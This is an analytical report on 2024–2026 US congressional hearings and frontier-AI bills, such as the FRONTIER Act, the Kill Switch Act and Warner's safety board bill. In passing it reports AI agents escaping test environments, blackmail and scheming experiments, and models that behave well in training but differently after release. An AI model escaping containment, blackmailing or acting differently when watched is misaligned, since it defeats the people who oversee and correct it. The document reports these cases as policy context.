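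Developers would have to give the program information about their systems and could not release a system until it met the program's criteria, PYMNTS reports. The program would look for loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, and threats to critical infrastructure. Within 360 days of the Act's enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the plan would cover possible standards or licensing, monitoring of hardware and cloud services, and the structure of a new agency.

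The Act's sponsors, Blumenthal and Hawley, convened and attended the hearing, and the timing is consistent with the testimony having influenced the Act. But they had published their own framework for an AI law a year before the hearing, so the Act's ideas may have come from there. An idea would be good evidence of the testimony's influence only if it appeared in both the testimony and the Act but not in the framework.

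| Request in September 2024 | Framework of 2023 | Act of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes, as a condition of a licence | Yes, through the Energy Department |
| Licensing of developers | Yes | Only as an option in the later plan |
| Independent oversight body | Yes | No, but the plan would propose an agency structure |
| Compulsory disclosure | Yes, partly to the public | Yes, to the government |
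| Liability for harm | Yes | No; the senators put it in separate bills |
| Marks on AI-generated content | Yes | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No | No; Grassley's bill covers it |

No row meets that standard. The senators had proposed pre-release testing and disclosure before the witnesses spoke. The Act omits whistleblower protection, the only request in the table that was new to the senators. It is also milder than the framework on licensing, which Harris had supported.

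Some of the Act's features seem to come from elsewhere. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same 10²⁶-operation figure and told the Energy Department to develop tests for nuclear, biological and other dangers. None of the four witnesses' main recommendations named that department. The Act also mentions "scheming behavior", a term that Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, did much to popularise with experiments it published in December 2024, after the hearing.

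The strongest evidence that the hearing influenced the Act is the Act's emphasis on loss of control. The framework had not singled out that risk, and Saunders had explained to Blumenthal why a system might behave well in training and differently after release. But the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had warned the same subcommittee about uncontrollable systems in July 2023, and Anthropic had published its blackmail experiment a few months before the Act appeared. In their memo, as quoted by PYMNTS, the senators wrote that the program would collect data on the likelihood of "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries". They gave the danger as their reason and did not credit a witness. The link is therefore plausible but fairly weak, and the hearing probably gave the two senators better arguments for a bill they already intended to write.

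### The frontier bills and their stated triggers

The table lists the Hawley-Blumenthal Act and six later proposals. Warner's bill had no number when he brought it to the Senate floor, and the SAFE AI Act was still an outline.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Date | Main duty | Trigger that sponsors named | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Sept 29, 2025 | Pass federal tests before release | Danger of loss of control and weapons use | Sponsors still seeking a vote in September 2026 |
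| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | July 23, 2026 | Follow a safety framework, report incidents, accept outside checks | Mythos; then the OpenAI incident | Referred to two House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | July 23, 2026 | Keep the ability to shut models down | OpenAI incident | Introduced |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Whitesides (D) and a Republican | Aug 2026 | CAISI tracks AI systems' ability to do AI research | Statement by AI company employees; OpenAI incident | Introduced |
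| Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Sept 23, 2026 | Do not build superintelligence; pause advanced development until a regulator is ready | Recent incidents and the companies' own warnings | Introduced |
| AI Safety Board bill | Warner (D), Schatz (D) | Sept 29, 2026 | Give a federal board access 45 days before release | Widespread agreement on the need to act | Cruz blocked it |
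| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Nov 19, 2026 | Follow a safety framework, report incidents, accept outside checks | Recent incidents and experts' warnings | Outline only |

None of the stated triggers is a hearing. By early December 2026, none of the seven bills had become law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027.

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the seven. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that it went from a 269-page discussion draft to an introduced bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the detailed rules, receive incident reports and license independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that would check developers.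 According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*, large developers would need a certificate that they follow their chosen framework, but only the very largest would have to let a licensed body judge whether their safety practices were adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

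Toner asked the Senate in 2024 for a federal authority to license AI auditors, and the FRONTIER Act would create one. This is the closest match between the 2024 testimony and any bill in the table. The testimony may have influenced the Act, but the link is uncertain because a California bill had proposed similar private verifiers in 2025, and neither Trahan nor Obernolte was at the Senate hearing.

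The documented trigger for the Kill Switch Act is the OpenAI incident. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill "in light of" OpenAI's admission, according to a news report in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Reuters reported that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", a phrase the Hawley-Blumenthal memo had used ten months earlier. Moran had also questioned Beall about a red line for AI at the June 2025 hearing on China. Beall endorsed the bill, saying "brakes are the reason cars go fast", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. His endorsement shows that he and Moran still agreed, but not that either had persuaded the other.

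The bill has a large gap. In an August interview, Lieu said it would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He called them a difficult problem because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it. Harris made the same point to the Senate in 2024 but concluded that no AI law should exempt open-weight models.

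Insiders helped produce one of these bills, though not by testifying at a hearing. The Office of Rep. George Whitesides describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement in which AI company employees asked for tools to pace automated AI development. The bill, however, would only measure how far such development had advanced.

### The SAFE draft and the pace of development

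Beyer said that the drafters of the SAFE AI Act were still taking advice on its text. A separate Senate bill of July 2026, described in AIP's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026* (2026), has the same short name. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, came out seven weeks after Hawley's hearing on rogue agents, so the witnesses there could have influenced it.

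The testimony may have influenced the draft bill on transparency. Painter wanted more disclosure of incidents, and the draft would make reporting compulsory. Hobbhahn wanted independent tests throughout development. Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes", but she wanted companies to show they had done the necessary work before a system went into wide use. A check only at that point would not have caught the escape of OpenAI's agents, which happened months before any release. Jacobs complained about models that break out of test environments, so the final text may also cover earlier stages of development.

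The draft and the testimony differ widely on the pace of AI development. Kokotajlo told the senators that companies should cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from about half to perhaps a tenth. In their announcement, the sponsors mention no limit on computing power, research or the speed of development. They promise only "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, whereas Kokotajlo proposed slowing development generally. Using that authority would also depend on somebody recognising the danger in time, and Kokotajlo's main fear was that nobody would.

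Kokotajlo's idea had little support in the other bills. Lieu stressed in August that his bill would not slow companies down while they build their models. The FRONTIER Act allows development to be suspended, but again only in an emergency. The Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act goes much further than Kokotajlo's proposal, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). But its sponsors had unveiled it a week before he testified.

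Beyer attributed the urgency to recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". The September 30 witnesses had given such warnings, as had Coxon, Hinton and the employees who signed the July statement. The announcement does not single out the hearing, so its influence on the draft is plausible but undocumented.

### The Senate floor on September 29, 2026

The Senate can pass a bill in minutes by unanimous consent if no senator objects. The procedure works well for uncontroversial measures, and it also lets the minority party bring a bill to the floor that the majority leader has not scheduled. Warner used it on September 29, the day before Hawley's hearing. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the exchange.

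Warner's bill would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Under President Trump's June order, by comparison, companies could choose whether to give the government early access, for up to 30 days.

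Warner said he had pared the bill down as far as possible. He said every senator he had spoken to thought Congress needed to act, and warned that if it got safety wrong, it might never get to jobs, liability or national security. Schatz doubted that companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of the share price. Kim, the ranking member at the next day's hearing, mentioned incidents AI companies had disclosed in recent weeks and said the bill could be part of a broader effort to keep control.

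Cruz objected, saying that he shared the concern about safety warnings but that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also said a federal standard should deal with the growing patchwork of state laws, and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. Congress, he said, must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

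Cruz's complaint about haste was fair, because the bill did not yet have a number and no committee had examined its text, which would regulate some of the country's largest companies. His complaint about secrecy was less convincing because he was negotiating his own bill behind closed doors. His worry about the Commerce Department was also somewhat at odds with those negotiations. Two weeks earlier, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Cruz could answer that demanding proof is a smaller power than setting standards, especially if a judge makes the final decision.

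Hawley's hearing cannot have led to Warner's bill, because the bill's main idea was already at least ten weeks old. Just before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Warner had proposed compulsory testing by the National Security Agency (NSA) in his office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), a package that also covered competition between AI agents. The law firm King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* described the package as the first federal mandate for pre-release access to frontier models. By September Warner had replaced the NSA with a civilian board, a change he did not attribute to a witness.

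An objection to unanimous consent blocks the request without a vote, so there is no count of the bill's supporters. Warner might have picked up Republican votes in a roll call, since Hawley wrote in the *Washington Post* the same day that models should have to undergo national security tests before deployment. Warner's request put Cruz's reasons for objecting on the record but revealed little about whether the bill could pass.

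### Johnson, and the talks between Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar

While the Senate argued, Speaker Johnson was at the White House with President Trump and the heads of Nvidia, Meta, Anthropic and other companies. Johnson said afterwards that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and continue to deliberate, but he did not commit to any legislation. He praised the industry's statement of principles, which promised internal and external review. The accord that Trump and the executives signed that day was slightly more favorable to legislation than Johnson was, saying that it might make sense to codify the steps over time.

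His position matters because the Speaker largely controls which bills reach the House floor. He had told CNN two weeks earlier that he wanted a "partnership" with AI companies (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*). That same week, 107 House Democrats asked him to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Action, not vacation*). A partnership can work as long as the companies want the same thing as the government, but Schatz's point about share prices is a reason to expect that they won't always.

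In the Senate, talks among Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar seemed close to producing a bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on September 10 that senators might introduce one the following week. By the next day, senators were disagreeing about how far the bill should go, although Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered it the most likely route to action that year. Stan reported that the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Everett and Gold reported on September 29 that the talks had stalled.

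The list of supporters helps to explain why. Gold and Wu reported that OpenAI was the company most in favour, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the bill would let the industry police itself. The coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation had made keeping state laws one of its minimum terms, but Cruz preferred to override them. The strength of a duty of care also depends on who decides what care is reasonable.

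### What explains the rise in bills

If hearings did not set off these bills, something else did, and there are at least five candidates.

The July incident has the best documentary support. Lieu and Moran cited it, as did Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the FRONTIER Act. She said an AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment "just this week" and that such incidents should not stay behind closed doors, according to Capitol Releases. Trahan told Nextgov/FCW that the incident could be the first in a series of escalating accidents (*Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta then disclosed their own incidents, which kept attention on the subject in August. But Moran's incident-reporting bill, the FRONTIER Act's parent draft and Warner's testing proposal all predated OpenAI's disclosure, so the incident explains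 why lawmakers hurried better than it explains what they proposed.

Coxon's warning of September 8 came too late to influence four of the seven proposals in the table, but it changed the demand for votes. Five days later, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said that lawmakers needed to "act urgently", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026), and the letter from 107 House Democrats followed within the week. It is hard to separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of the summer's accidents, since the coalition's letter to Senate leaders cited both the accidents and whistleblowers' accounts.

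The elections gave members a reason to want a bill they could show voters. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Democrats relied on scepticism about AI to win in November. Yet the FRONTIER, Kill Switch and SAFE proposals all had sponsors from both parties, and the three SAFE sponsors published their outline two weeks after the elections, too late to help anyone's campaign. Electoral motives probably explain more of September's letters and floor speeches than of the detailed drafting.

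Mesa also reports that a member of Jeffries's staff built an AI program to follow Democrats' posts. In September, after Coxon resigned, the program recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". Jeffries's office said that he did not know about the program and never used its material, so the recommendation is no guide to his strategy. However, it fits the complaint that politicians can use hearings in place of legislation.

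State laws best explain the contents of the FRONTIER Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the parent draft closely follows California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, including on safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. State laws also helped motivate the bill. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Obernolte had looked for months for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that preemption was a central part of his bargain with Trahan. As more states regulated AI, companies had more to gain from a single federal rule, and a Democrat could ask for more in exchange. The SAFE sponsors' draft would instead let states go further than the federal rules.

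Companies also tried to shape the bills. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the blueprint's most important requirements depended on things that did not yet exist, such as measures of loss of control and a supply of certified assessors. That criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act, since its licensed verifiers would need an agreed way to verify. A draft bill that Anthropic had been giving to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. Anthropic's draft became public three months after the FRONTIER Act, so it looks more like an attempt to steer a law the company expected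 than a cause of the rise in bills.

These explanations are reasonably compatible. State laws provided text and a reason to bargain, Mythos got Trahan involved, the July incident made the subject urgent, and Coxon and the election increased the pressure for votes. Hearings may have prepared some members to react quickly. Moran had been asking about automated AI research a year before he cosponsored the Kill Switch Act, and Hawley and Blumenthal already had a bill. This contribution would be real but very hard to document, since bills and press releases are unlikely to record how a member came to understand a subject.

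### A select committee and the plans for 2027

According to the Associated Press, Senate Democrats were debating in November how to set up guardrails quickly once they take control, and one option was a select committee that a senator had proposed. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) called for a joint committee of both chambers, arguing that automated AI research was too dangerous and too close for the usual process.

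A select committee could hire technical staff and spare witnesses from explaining the basics to one committee after another. Its usefulness would depend on the powers granted by the resolution that creates it. If it could only investigate, like the House select committee on China, it would still have to persuade the Commerce committees to act. If it could approve bills, the chairs of those committees would have to give up some of their jurisdiction. Research by Baumgartner and Jones suggests another drawback, which is that a single committee with clear jurisdiction may come to see the issue in only one way.

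The first investigations of 2027 may focus more on chips than on rogue agents. On November 23 Jeffries, the Democratic nominee for Speaker, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department, according to Hendrix and Jackson's tracker, which also has categories for AI companies, data centers and surveillance. But the headline of a December 4 Associated Press report, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), suggests a broader agenda, which would include Hassan's planned hearing on AI risks.

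Passing bills will be harder than holding hearings. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, so a Democrat will be able to schedule a markup of Warner's bill or one like it. But Cruz can still object to unanimous consent, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. President Trump, who said in September that companies could regulate themselves because their leaders are "outstanding people", can veto whatever passes. Democrats will therefore need Republican partners such as Hawley, Obernolte, Moran and Maloy, who disagree with one another about whether states should keep their own AI laws.
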